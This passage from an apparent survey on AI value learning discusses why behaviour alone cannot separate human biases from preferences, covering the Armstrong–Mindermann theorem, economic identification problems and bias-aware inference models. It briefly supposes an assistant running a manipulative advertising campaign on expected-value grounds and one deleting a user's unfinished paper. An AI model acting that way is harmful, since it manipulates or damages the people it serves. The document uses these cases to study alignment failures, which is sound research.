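Other recent studies examine the choices models make for themselves or while simulating people. These are weaker evidence of how a model predicts users will behave, because a model could choose rationally and still predict human errors. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that, without explicit instructions, reasoning models consistently maximised expected gains. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares reasoning models with conversational ones and reports systematic differences between models' and people's risky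 choices.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that models simulating participants in business experiments were more rational than people on average. In a demand-forecasting task, the study measured how strongly each forecast reacted to the latest sales. When demand was stable, the best reaction was 0 and people's was 0.59. When demand was unstable, the best reaction was 0.94 and people's was 0.89. The models reacted less than people in both settings, which brought them closer to the best forecast when demand was stable but further from it when it was unstable. In this task, the models seem to have been more cautious about new information rather than more rational.

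In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) found clearer departures from rational choice. They gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts described the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, and others as a routine replacement. These descriptions were meant to leave the products' usefulness unchanged, but on average they more than doubled how often the models chose the expensive option.

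People's choices shift in the same direction. Sun and colleagues tested the theory that this happens because people care more about quality and less about price when they think of a purchase as a pleasure. In the ten models where they could measure these effects, only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes. A model's choices can therefore resemble people's without having the same cause, and its predictions may fail when prices or qualities change. Reasoning step by step did not reliably reduce the effect of the descriptions.

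### Models trained on human choices

If a language model's theory of choice comes from its training data, developers can change it by training the model on what people actually do. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) notes that an early Llama model predicted people's risky choices poorly without such training. More recently, Binz and colleagues trained a model called Centaur on human behaviour, and it predicted people's behaviour better than specialised psychological models did.

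In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to predict the percentage of people who chose each option in a problem. They used about 13,100 problems from choices13k for training and 1,462 others for testing. The model's typical error was about 12 percentage points with each of three training methods. Typical errors in Liu and colleagues' prediction test ranged from 34 to 45 points, although many of those predictions were all-or-nothing, which makes large errors more likely.

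One of the three methods rewarded the model for reasoning that led to accurate predictions. After this training, the model still calculated expected values but referred more often to psychological factors and biases. When the researchers replaced the human data with choices that maximised expected value, the model's reasoning changed to fit those choices. Training can therefore change a language model's assumption that people are rational.

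Accurate prediction may not require a language model. The best earlier neural network for this dataset, which received the probabilities and payoffs as numbers, had a typical error of about 11 points, compared with about 14 for a network based on prospect theory. Zhu and colleagues' model also predicts how groups choose, not individuals. It could learn that 71% of people choose a gamble without learning whether the other 29% made a mistake or preferred the safer option.

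## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a bias from a preference

A system that could predict every choice a person will ever make would still have to decide which choices were mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot determine this, however much of it the system sees. The theorems about slightly wrong models assumed that the system starts with a specific planner, whereas here it has to infer the planner and the reward function together.

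### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows the person's whole policy and how the world responds to her actions, so it would learn nothing more by watching her for longer. It only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. A planner and reward function that together produce the policy are *compatible* with it.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves in its first theorem that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy is enough. Someone who eats lunch every day might love food, hate it or not care about it, given a suitable planner.

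The woman who chooses between videos and an evening course can be in two states. In one she chooses on the night, and in the other she books the next evening in advance. If we ignore her random slips, she always picks videos on the night and always books the course in advance. The sensible explanation is that the course is better for her and she has present bias. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* pairs that also fit her choices and would fit any other policy equally well.

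| Explanation | Rewards on the night (videos, course) | Rewards in advance (videos, course) | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 2, 5 | 2, 5 | Halves everything that comes after the present evening |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Picks videos on the night and the course in advance, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the action with the higher immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the action with the lower immediate reward |

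The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, so she never makes a mistake. Under the anti-greedy pair, every choice she makes is a mistake. All four pairs predict the same choices, but an assistant would act differently under each. It would arrange the course every evening under the sensible pair, repeat her choices under the greedy pair, and reverse them under the anti-greedy pair. Under the indifferent pair, it might do anything.

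The greedy explanation still fits the behaviour if the system assumes noisy rationality. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of each action's probability is a reward function that reproduces the behaviour. If the woman picks videos on 88% of evenings and β = 1, videos get a reward of ln 0.88 = −0.13 and the course gets ln 0.12 = −2.1. Because the probabilities in each state add up to one, every state has the same value under this reward, so she has no reason to plan ahead. A system could explain even years of patient study as a series of choices made for their immediate reward.

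Observing a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can resolve much of the usual ambiguity about their rewards. More environments don't help here, because the system already has information on what the woman would do in every environment.

#### The cost of not knowing

*Regret* is the reward an assistant loses by following its own policy instead of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. For any policy the assistant might follow,

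its largest regret over all reward functions ≥ ½ × the largest regret that any policy could have

Suppose the assistant chooses once between videos and the course, and rewards must lie between −1 and 1. Its largest possible regret is 2, which occurs if it picks the course when the course is worth −1 and videos are worth 1. If it tosses a coin instead, its average regret is 1 both in that case and in the opposite one. This halves the worst-case average regret, and no strategy does better, because every reward function has an opposite. Whatever the assistant gains under one it loses under the other, so its regrets in these two cases add up to at least 2, and one of them must be at least 1.

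According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit the data and act as if it were the true one. The paper instead proposes choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss. This is useful if other assumptions have already ruled out some of the candidates. If every reward function is still a candidate, the result is the coin toss again.

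### Why a preference for simple explanations may not help

The indifferent planner looks like a cheat, and scientists usually rule out such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A system with a simplicity prior considers an explanation half as plausible for each extra bit in its program.

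No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, those lines assign a reward of 1 to the action the policy picks, then select the action with the highest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations that fit the behaviour.

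A similar trick reverses any explanation. It puts a minus sign in front of every reward and adds a step that removes the sign before planning. The woman's behaviour stays the same, but videos are now worth −2 to her and the course −5, so an assistant that relied on this explanation would give her videos every night. The reversed explanation is about as short as the original.

Both results require a "reasonable" programming language, one that can express these basic operations briefly. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character and every other pair is enormously long. Researchers have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

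Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove the last part of the argument, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function is compatible with any policy | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs | Proved for reasonable languages |
| Reversing a pair hardly changes its complexity | Proved for reasonable languages |
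| The sensible pair is far from the simplest | Conjectured |

Three informal arguments support the conjecture. One is that a sensible pair has to contain a detailed account of human error. For anchoring, the pair would have to specify why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it affects each individual. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because in them the person either never makes a mistake or makes the same one at every step.

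Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, so choosing one verdict adds information that the policy lacks. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, participants disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risky choices, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. In 1984, Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple rule without finding one. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this is only suggestive.

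Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time penalises the greedy pair, which must run the policy once for every available action, but the indifferent pair takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favours the indifferent pair, whose rewards are all zero, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy pair.

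### Better prediction leads only to imitation

Two years earlier, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described the problem informally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined a system with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, which has to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano considered even this easy version wide open.

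Even a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a system imitate her. To do better than she does, the system has to know which parts of her behaviour to discard. In the two-state example, it could discard either the choices she makes on the night or the ones she makes in advance, and a complete table of both doesn't determine which it should discard. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". He expects it to be at least as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour.

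Christiano accepts that simple models of error are good enough in narrow domains where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, which fits the success of inferred rewards in Google Maps. He doubts they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. He describes a problem that nobody has solved, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem goes further and rules out any solution that uses the policy alone.

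### Discount rates in economics

Economists have long faced a milder form of the problem. They use *dynamic discrete choice* models to study how people who consider the future choose among a few options in schooling, work and retirement. These models assume rational planning, so the planner is almost completely fixed. Even so, John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone do not reveal people's discount factor.

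*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows that choices reveal how much a person values each option only if the researcher first fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences on choice, and the value of one reference option both now and later. Exactly one set of values for the remaining options then fits the data. If the researcher fixes any of these differently, another set fits equally well.

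For example, suppose a household turns down a fridge that costs $300 more than another but saves $100 of electricity at the end of each of the next five years. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the savings are worth $430 today, so the household must dislike something else about the fridge enough to give up a gain of $130. With a factor of 0.6, the savings are worth only $138, and the household might turn the fridge down even if it liked the design enough to pay an extra $100 for it. The refusal could therefore come from either an unusual taste or great impatience.

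Magnac and Thesmar cite Charles Manski's proof that any model of forward-looking people makes the same predictions as some model of people who ignore the future entirely. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether people consider the future. Even if the discount factor is known, potential shaping can change the rewards without changing the behaviour, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes for noisy rationality.

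#### Adding an assumption

Abbring and Daljord (2018) report in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that researchers usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95. A less arbitrary approach is to look for something that changes an option's future consequences without changing what it is worth today. Economists call this an *exclusion restriction*. Suppose the government announces that electricity prices will rise in two years. An efficient fridge still looks and costs the same, so if more households now buy one, the size of the increase indicates how much weight they give to the future.

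Magnac and Thesmar proved that a restriction of this general type can determine the discount factor. However, Abbring and Daljord point out that the proof applies the restriction to a complicated comparison between two sequences of choices, which is hard to check in practice. The more natural restriction, on today's value alone, can leave several possible discount factors. For instance, a change that brings a household $10 a year from now and costs it $10 the year after is worth 10γ − 10γ² today, where γ is the discount factor. If the household acts as if this change were worth $2.40, γ could be 0.4 or 0.6.

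The exclusion restriction is itself an assumption about what people value. It would fail if the announcement made efficient fridges fashionable. Abbring and Daljord show that it rules out some patterns of choice, so data can sometimes refute it, but the researcher still has to assume it rather than infer it from the data.

### Four replies

#### The sensible explanation might be the simplest

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that the case against simplicity would also count against using it in physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. Someone could instead propose empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. This would be nearly as simple as the simplest explanation, but physicists do not conclude from this that simplicity is useless.

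Kokotajlo also challenged the conjecture directly, arguing that although the sensible pair may be very complex, human behaviour is too. If behaviour comes from something like a planner pursuing a reward function, the shortest program for the policy might work by running the sensible pair. In that case, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the sensible one because they contain the policy.

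The comparison with physics is the weaker of these points. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong notes that two physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. But two reward functions that predict the same behaviour are not, because an assistant will act differently depending on which one it maximises. Physicists also use laws to work out what would have happened in other circumstances, which they can't learn from a list of events alone. The woman's policy already covers every circumstance, so asking what she would have done in other circumstances doesn't help to choose between explanations of her behaviour.

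The attack on the conjecture succeeds because Armstrong and Mindermann need the sensible pair to be more complex than the policy, but give reasons only to think that it is complex. Yet even if the sensible pair were the shortest of all, its reversed version would be only slightly longer. If the difference were three bits, the odds would be 8 to 1 in favour of the right explanation, and measuring length in another reasonable language might shrink or reverse that advantage. That is weak evidence for a system that will act on the answer. Kokotajlo himself suspected that simplicity would not be enough, partly because a brain may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function.

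#### One planner for many tasks

People presumably bring the same habits of mind to many tasks, so a system might learn someone's planner from some tasks and use it in others. This would rule out explanations that use a different planner for each task, but not the greedy planner, which is the same in every task, or a reversed planner.

The approach becomes more powerful if the system knows the rewards in some tasks, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes. Suppose the woman may keep either a $5 note or a $10 note, and she takes the $10. If she wants money, she is not anti-greedy. Hardly anyone would dispute that she wants money, but it is still an assumption about her values that her choice cannot confirm. (Shah and colleagues tried both known rewards and an assumption that people are close to rational.)

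The system also has to assume that the planner carries over to the new tasks. This assumption may fail for present bias, because experiments find less of it for money than for other rewards. A planner learned from the woman's choices about money would probably underestimate how much present bias affects her choices about the videos.

#### Evidence other than choices

Asking her what she wants does not resolve the ambiguity by itself, because answering a question is also an action, and a complete policy already includes everything she would say. If she says she wishes she went to the course more often, her answer is evidence about her values only if the system assumes that she knows what she wants and reports it honestly. That assumption is often reasonable, though people can also answer in ways that make them look good.

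Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. These goals are opposites here, yet both explain the call. Looking inside the person might provide better evidence than behaviour alone.

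If Alice were a computer program, a researcher could read the code to see which of two versions she was. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. But reading the code would distinguish them only if the parts labelled as estimates of winning really did estimate that. A human brain has no labels, so a researcher has to decide what each pattern of activity represents.

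#### People manage it every day

People often agree about what someone else wants, and Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that they can do so even when that person fails. Someone who sees a man tugging at a locked door concludes that he wants to go in and that he hasn't realised the door is locked, without considering that he might enjoy tugging at handles.

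Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers too, so they conclude that people infer what others want by relying on shared assumptions that they did not learn from watching behaviour. Some of these might come from introspection, since people know some of their own wants directly and can suppose that others are similar. A machine could borrow such assumptions. The system built by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for example, assumes that people plan a little, act and then plan again, so it can infer a person's goal even from a failed attempt.

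Agreement between observers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the observers may share a mistaken assumption. One example is the assumption of noisy rationality, which fitted people's judgements in Liu and colleagues' study.

### Which assumption about value?

Separating a bias from a preference requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a belief about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot provide this belief. They connect this to David Hume's argument that no set of facts implies what ought to be.

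The system needs such an assumption even more when it can change people. Someone who buys a product after a manipulative advertisement may now want it, or the advertisement may have overridden what she wants. Both explanations fit the purchase. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant might manipulate people even if it considers the first explanation very unlikely. Suppose that leaving a user alone is worth 5 units to her, and that a campaign could give her a craving for something cheap and plentiful. The assistant thinks there is a 1% chance that satisfying the craving is worth 600 units to her and a 99% chance that it is worth nothing. The campaign's expected value is then 6 units, which is more than 5, so the assistant runs it.

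#### Taking choices at face value

*Revealed preference*, Paul Samuelson's approach from the 1930s, treats what a person chooses as what she prefers. Its appeal is that nobody can overrule her. On this approach, the woman prefers videos on the night and the course in advance. An economist can make these preferences consistent, for example by supposing that she would rather not have videos available at all. But if every choice is correct by definition, an assistant can never help her choose better. Armstrong and Mindermann accept the approach as an approximation in many cases, but object that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

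#### Choices, minus the suspect ones

In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious rule for *behavioural welfare economics*, the study of what is good for people who make mistakes. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the conditions. This rule cannot rank the videos and the course, since she chooses each under some conditions. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the analyst discard choices if other evidence, such as findings about attention or memory, suggests that the person misunderstood her options.

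An analyst who discards the choices the woman made on the night will conclude that the course is better for her, and one who discards her advance bookings will conclude that videos are. But she may understand both options well at both times, in which case evidence about misunderstanding gives no reason to discard either set of choices. The analyst then has to decide which of her two points of view should count.

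Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in 2008 that choices can reveal mistakes if the economist states openly what people are assumed to value. Suppose a gambler who has just seen a fair coin land heads three times chooses a bet that pays $9 if the next toss is tails over one that pays $10 if it is heads. If she cares about the money and not about the coin, she must believe that tails has a probability of at least 10/19, or about 53%, which is false. This inference is convincing because the assumption about what she values is convincing. For the evenings, a similar assumption would have to specify how much tonight's pleasure should count against tomorrow's benefit, which is the question in dispute.

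#### No rational self to uncover

Robert Sugden rejects the idea that correcting people's choices reveals their underlying preferences. In 2016, he, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux argued that behavioural welfare economics pictures each person as having an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, which psychological errors distort. They see no reason in psychology to believe that this agent exists. For instance, the students in the anchoring experiment may have had no true price in mind for a cordless keyboard until they were asked, in which case removing the anchor's influence would not reveal a true price.

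Sugden would judge an economic arrangement by the opportunities it gives people. A recommendation service could offer the woman both activities and leave the choice to her, but it has to put one of them at the top of the screen, and his criterion is little help in deciding which. Some people also want fewer opportunities, as Beth did when she avoided the doughnut shop.

#### Bias as a sensible use of limited thought

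*Resource rationality*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, tries to derive the planner from theory. It assumes that people use the mental strategy that maximises

expected utility − cost of thinking

On this view, anchoring happens because people start from a number at hand and adjust it only until further thought isn't worth the effort. The theory greatly narrows the range of planners if the researcher already knows what the person values. Otherwise, the greedy pair passes the test easily, because someone who values whatever she does gets the highest possible reward with almost no thinking. The effort of thinking is also hard to observe. A shopper who doesn't compare prices may find comparing them tiring or may not care about the money.

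Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a theory that explains biases as the best strategies for an ancestral environment has to assume that human goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they consider certainly false. Christiano similarly writes that the most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises is something like reproductive success. Some biases also do not seem to come from too little thinking, as when a smoker knows the risks but still smokes.

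#### Something other than preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Tan Zhi-Xuan wrote with colleagues in 2024, questions whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences. It argues that people often construct preferences on the spot from deeper, sometimes conflicting values, so a single reward function leaves out much of what matters to them. It proposes that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, which the people it affects could agree on. A study assistant would then encourage the woman to attend her course because that is a study assistant's job, without having to calculate how much she values the future.

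This works best for narrow roles. The standards for a general personal assistant would surely include doing what the client wants, so the assistant would still have to decide whether the videos are a lapse or a preference. The people affected may also disagree about the standards. To predict what they would agree to, a developer has to interpret what they say and do, which again requires assuming something about when they are mistaken.

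## Building known biases into the inference

If behaviour alone can't show which choices are mistakes, that knowledge has to come from elsewhere, and psychology is an obvious source. Researchers can build known biases into the model of how people choose, and the system can then infer which of those biases a person has along with what she wants. Evans and colleagues did this for Alice and Beth, who both prefer the vegetarian cafe but differ in whether they foresee that the doughnut shop on the way will tempt them.

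### The restaurant model

The town is a small grid with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. One branch is close to the starting point and the other is beside the short route to the cafe. Each place gives one amount of utility on arrival and another a step later, so someone can enjoy a doughnut at first and regret it soon afterwards.

People in the model are noisily rational, except that the value of an action depends on how far ahead they are imagining it. This delay is d, counted in steps:

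P(action a in state s, imagined at delay d) ∝ exp(β × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k × d) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

The first term of EU is the utility of the action itself, discounted hyperbolically. The second is the expected utility of everything that follows, averaged over the next state s′ and the action a′ that the person expects to take there. To predict a′, she applies the first formula to her own future choice, so the calculation alternates between the two formulas until the walk ends.

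The naive and sophisticated types differ only in the delay they use for that prediction, since d is 0 when either of them acts. Alice, who is naive, uses d + 1, as if she will still be weighing the options from a distance when she chooses. Beth, who is sophisticated, uses 0, because the choice will be immediate by then.

This example uses the earlier values, with the doughnut worth 6, the cafe 10 and k = 1, and sets β = 1. The doughnut shop is four steps away. When Alice predicts what she will do there, she still discounts for those four steps. She values the doughnut at 1.2 and the cafe at 1.67, so she expects to walk past with probability 61%. Beth leaves out the four-step delay. She values the doughnut at 6 and the cafe at 5, so she expects to walk past with probability 27%. When they reach the shop, both will walk past with probability 27%.

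The model also allows false beliefs about the town. A person might think the Noodle Shop is probably open, plan her walk around that, and update her belief by Bayes' rule when she sees a closed door.

That leaves five things to infer: the utilities, the initial beliefs, the type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), the discounting strength k and the rationality coefficient β. Bayes' rule applies to all of them together:

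P(utilities, beliefs, type, k, β | actions) ∝ P(actions | utilities, beliefs, type, k, β) × P(utilities, beliefs, type, k, β)

Evans and colleagues gave each unknown a uniform prior within fixed limits, divided the continuous ones into a grid of values, and computed the probability of every combination. They modeled the person as a short program in WebPPL, a language that can infer a program's unknown inputs from its output. Adding another bias means editing a few lines of the program.

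### What the walks reveal

In this model, either Alice's choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, we can infer from her walk both which place she prefers and roughly how strongly. With the distances above and k = 1, she would set off for the cafe only if it was worth more than 1.2 times the doughnut, and give in at the door only if it was worth less than twice the doughnut. Beth's seven-step detour narrows the range to between 1.6 and 2 times, because below 1.6 the detour would not be worth the walk, and above 2 she could trust herself to take the short route.

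If the Noodle Shop is closed and Beth may not know it, her detour has another explanation. She may have wanted noodles, found the door shut and settled for the cafe. This explanation fits her walk well only if she was fairly sure the shop was open and valued noodles highly. The model gives each explanation a probability.

Over three walks, the same person ends up at the doughnut chain twice and at the cafe once, taking Beth's long detour to the cafe. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe. A model that leaves out time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

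An example with invented numbers shows how one detour can outweigh two doughnut visits. Suppose someone who prefers doughnuts and has no present bias would make each doughnut visit with probability 0.9 and the detour with probability 0.05. Someone who prefers the cafe but struggles with temptation might make each of the three walks with probability 0.4. The probability of all three walks is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.041 under the first explanation and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 under the second. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the second is now 61% likely. If the doughnut lover made fewer random errors, her detour would be even harder to explain. Similarly, in the real model, the probability that the person prefers the cafe but struggles with temptation rises above 0.59 when the prior allows less noise.

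### Human judges as the standard

No one can check what the walker in these episodes wanted, so Evans and colleagues compared their model with human judges, assuming that people are good at reading each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's walk. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen her go efficiently to the cafe in two episodes. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk. The earlier episodes had given them good reason to think that the walker preferred the cafe, and temptation was among the explanations they were given to rate.

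In the second experiment, another 71 people (31 for Alice and 40 for Beth) wrote their own explanations without knowing the walker's tastes or what she knew about the town. The researchers sorted the answers into categories that matched parts of the model. For both walks, the model's three leading explanations matched people's, but temptation was not first. People more often suggested that the walker had a false belief, such as not knowing about the nearer doughnut shop, or that she simply liked one branch better. The model also ranked these explanations higher, because temptation explains the walks only within a narrow range of utilities.

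In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks and said which place the walker preferred. The cafe got 54% of the answers, which is barely distinguishable from an even split. The paper gives a 95% interval of ±7 points, but for 50 people choosing between two answers, 7 points is one standard error, so the interval should be about ±14. The result is better evidence against the cruder theory that people think someone values most whatever she chooses most often, because people who only counted visits would nearly all have said doughnuts.

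Even close agreement with human judges could reflect a shared mistake. Evans and colleagues list two priorities for further work: finding a better standard and using more realistic settings.

### Wrong ideas about how things work

Evans and colleagues' walkers can be wrong about which shops are open, but they know what effect their own movements will have. Drivers on ice and beginners at a video game often misjudge the effects of their actions.

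In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer a person's mistaken beliefs about what her actions will do before they infer her goals. The Bellman update combines a reward with the probabilities of what happens next. Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes those probabilities as given and solves for the reward. Reddy and colleagues first record a person on tasks with a known reward and find the beliefs about cause and effect that make her actions most probable under noisy rationality. In a new task, they keep those beliefs fixed and infer what she is trying to do.

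Watching a person do one known task is not enough to identify her beliefs about what the buttons do. If she is always heading for the same target, her actions fit the belief that every button leads straight there. Recording several tasks rules out this explanation, because the same beliefs must explain how she moves toward different targets. The researchers also tried assuming that a person expects only results that some available action could really produce, as if she had confused one button with another.

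Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on a simulated person who moved around a seven-by-seven grid with her controls scrambled, so that pressing "left" might take her down. A standard method that assumed she understood the controls failed to learn her reward function. The same method recovered it accurately when it used her beliefs about the controls, which had first been inferred from tasks with known goals. A third method, which estimated beliefs and rewards together, did better than chance but much worse than this two-step method. They connect its difficulty to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

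They also ran a study with 12 people playing Lunar Lander. The players' actions made most sense if they believed the game ran more slowly than it did. For each key a player pressed, the system helped by working out where she expected the craft to go and choosing the control that would come closest to taking it there. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

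This is good evidence that the assistance helped, but weaker evidence that the inferred beliefs were correct. The assistance also lowered the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help any beginner. The "intent" in this study was the craft's next position, so only the simulation tested whether the method can recover a reward function. The method can in principle work without the known tasks, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the right beliefs too hard to learn. For tasks with continuous movement, they described a person's beliefs with at most seven numbers.

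### Planning that stops too soon

A person can know exactly how the world works and still fail to think far enough ahead. Suppose someone picks an orange prize over a blue one when both are easy to find, but picks the blue one when the route to the orange one is hard to work out, even if the best route is no longer than before. Noisy rationality can't explain the switch, because it makes the chance of an error depend on the value of the options and not on how hard they are to evaluate.

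Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give each person a planning budget n, the number of steps for which she searches before she acts. The system infers the budget along with the rewards:

P(action) = Σ P(n) × P(action | reward function, n)

The sum runs over possible budgets, and P(n) can differ between people or groups. In a maze with five exits, a walker with n = 5 examines the places she can reach in five moves, judges how promising each is, and heads for the one that seems best, with some random error.

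Jacob and colleagues simulated maze walkers with budgets from 1 to 20, then used records of people describing colours to a partner and playing chess. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The method predicted the next move in the mazes and chess, and the colour a speaker was describing in the colour game. The comparison method was noisy rationality in the first three rows and, in chess, an existing method that varied how much weight the search gives to a player's habitual moves.

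| Task | Comparison method | Inferred planning budget |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes, simulated walkers | 20% | 44% |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colours, games grouped by difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | 43.8% | 44.2% |

The method has a large advantage only in the mazes, where the simulated walkers searched exactly as it assumes. With real people, the two approaches nearly tie. The inferred budgets still make sense, since they are larger for stronger chess players and for players with more time per move. But everyone in the chess data wants to win, so the test shows how far people think ahead but not whether the method can discover an unknown goal.

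A system can identify a person's limitation and still be wrong about what she wants. In the maze study, Jacob and colleagues recovered the walkers' budgets almost perfectly, and they suggest that the remaining prediction errors came entirely from errors in the inferred rewards.

### Forgetting

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who keeps forgetting her passwords and resetting them. A system that assumes she remembers everything she has seen might conclude that she likes resetting passwords.

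*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who does the best she can with a faulty memory. The simulated user starts in a corridor. A room at one end contains an object, such as a ball, and the other end splits into two arms, one of which is marked with the same object. She has to look in the room, remember what she saw and walk to the matching arm. At every step, each of her memories of the object has a fixed chance of disappearing.

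Different rates of forgetting produce different habits:

- With perfect memory, she looks once and walks to the correct arm.
- At a rate of 40%, she stays in the room to look several times. One sighting has a 60% chance of surviving the next step, but if she has three, the chance that at least one survives is 94%.
- At 70%, she sets off, forgets and goes back to check.
- At 100%, she skips the room and guesses.

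An observer who knew nothing about her memory might conclude from the second habit that she liked the room, and from the fourth that she didn't care about the result.

Zhu and colleagues infer the rate with a *nested particle filter*. The system keeps a set of guesses about how quickly she forgets and, for each one, a set of guesses about what she remembers now. After every action, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action well. The average error in the estimated rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 90% within 45 steps and was 0.0087 after 100. A simulated assistant then used these estimates to decide how to help. It rarely interrupted users with good memories, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and gave more direct instructions to those who would immediately forget a reminder.

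The test involved no real people, and the system already knew the user's goal, the maze and the way her memory fails, so it only had to find the rate. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their account of memory is probably too simple for realistic users. Like Banerjee and colleagues' study of inattentive drivers, the experiment shows that a system can measure a limitation when it already knows what the person wants. Economic models of *rational inattention* come closer to inferring both the limitation and what the person wants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that these models assume gathering information takes mental effort, and use the same choices to estimate both the person's rewards and how heavily the person weighs that effort.

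### When the system corrects for the wrong bias

All these methods can fail if the person has a bias that the researcher left out. Shah and colleagues make this objection using the example of a graduate student who stays up late to finish a paper and still misses the deadline.

If her mistake was the planning fallacy, she wanted to submit on time and get some sleep, but she misjudged how much work was left. Suppose a late night has a value of −5 to her, submitting on time has a value of 20, and she thinks working tonight gives her a 90% chance of meeting the deadline. She expects working tonight to have a value of 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13, so she works. Now suppose the system models present bias but no other bias, and assumes she knows how much work is left. It calculates that she can't meet the deadline even if she works tonight. The only explanation left is that she enjoys writing late at night,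 so it infers a positive reward for something that has a value of −5 to her.

The two explanations call for opposite kinds of help. If she underestimated the work, an assistant should give her a realistic estimate and suggest that she start sooner. If she loves the late nights, it could delete the unfinished paper so that she can enjoy writing it again, an absurd result that Shah and colleagues use as an example. Present bias is well documented, but correcting for it here makes the inference worse. Shah and colleagues warn that the wrong model of a bias can perform arbitrarily badly.

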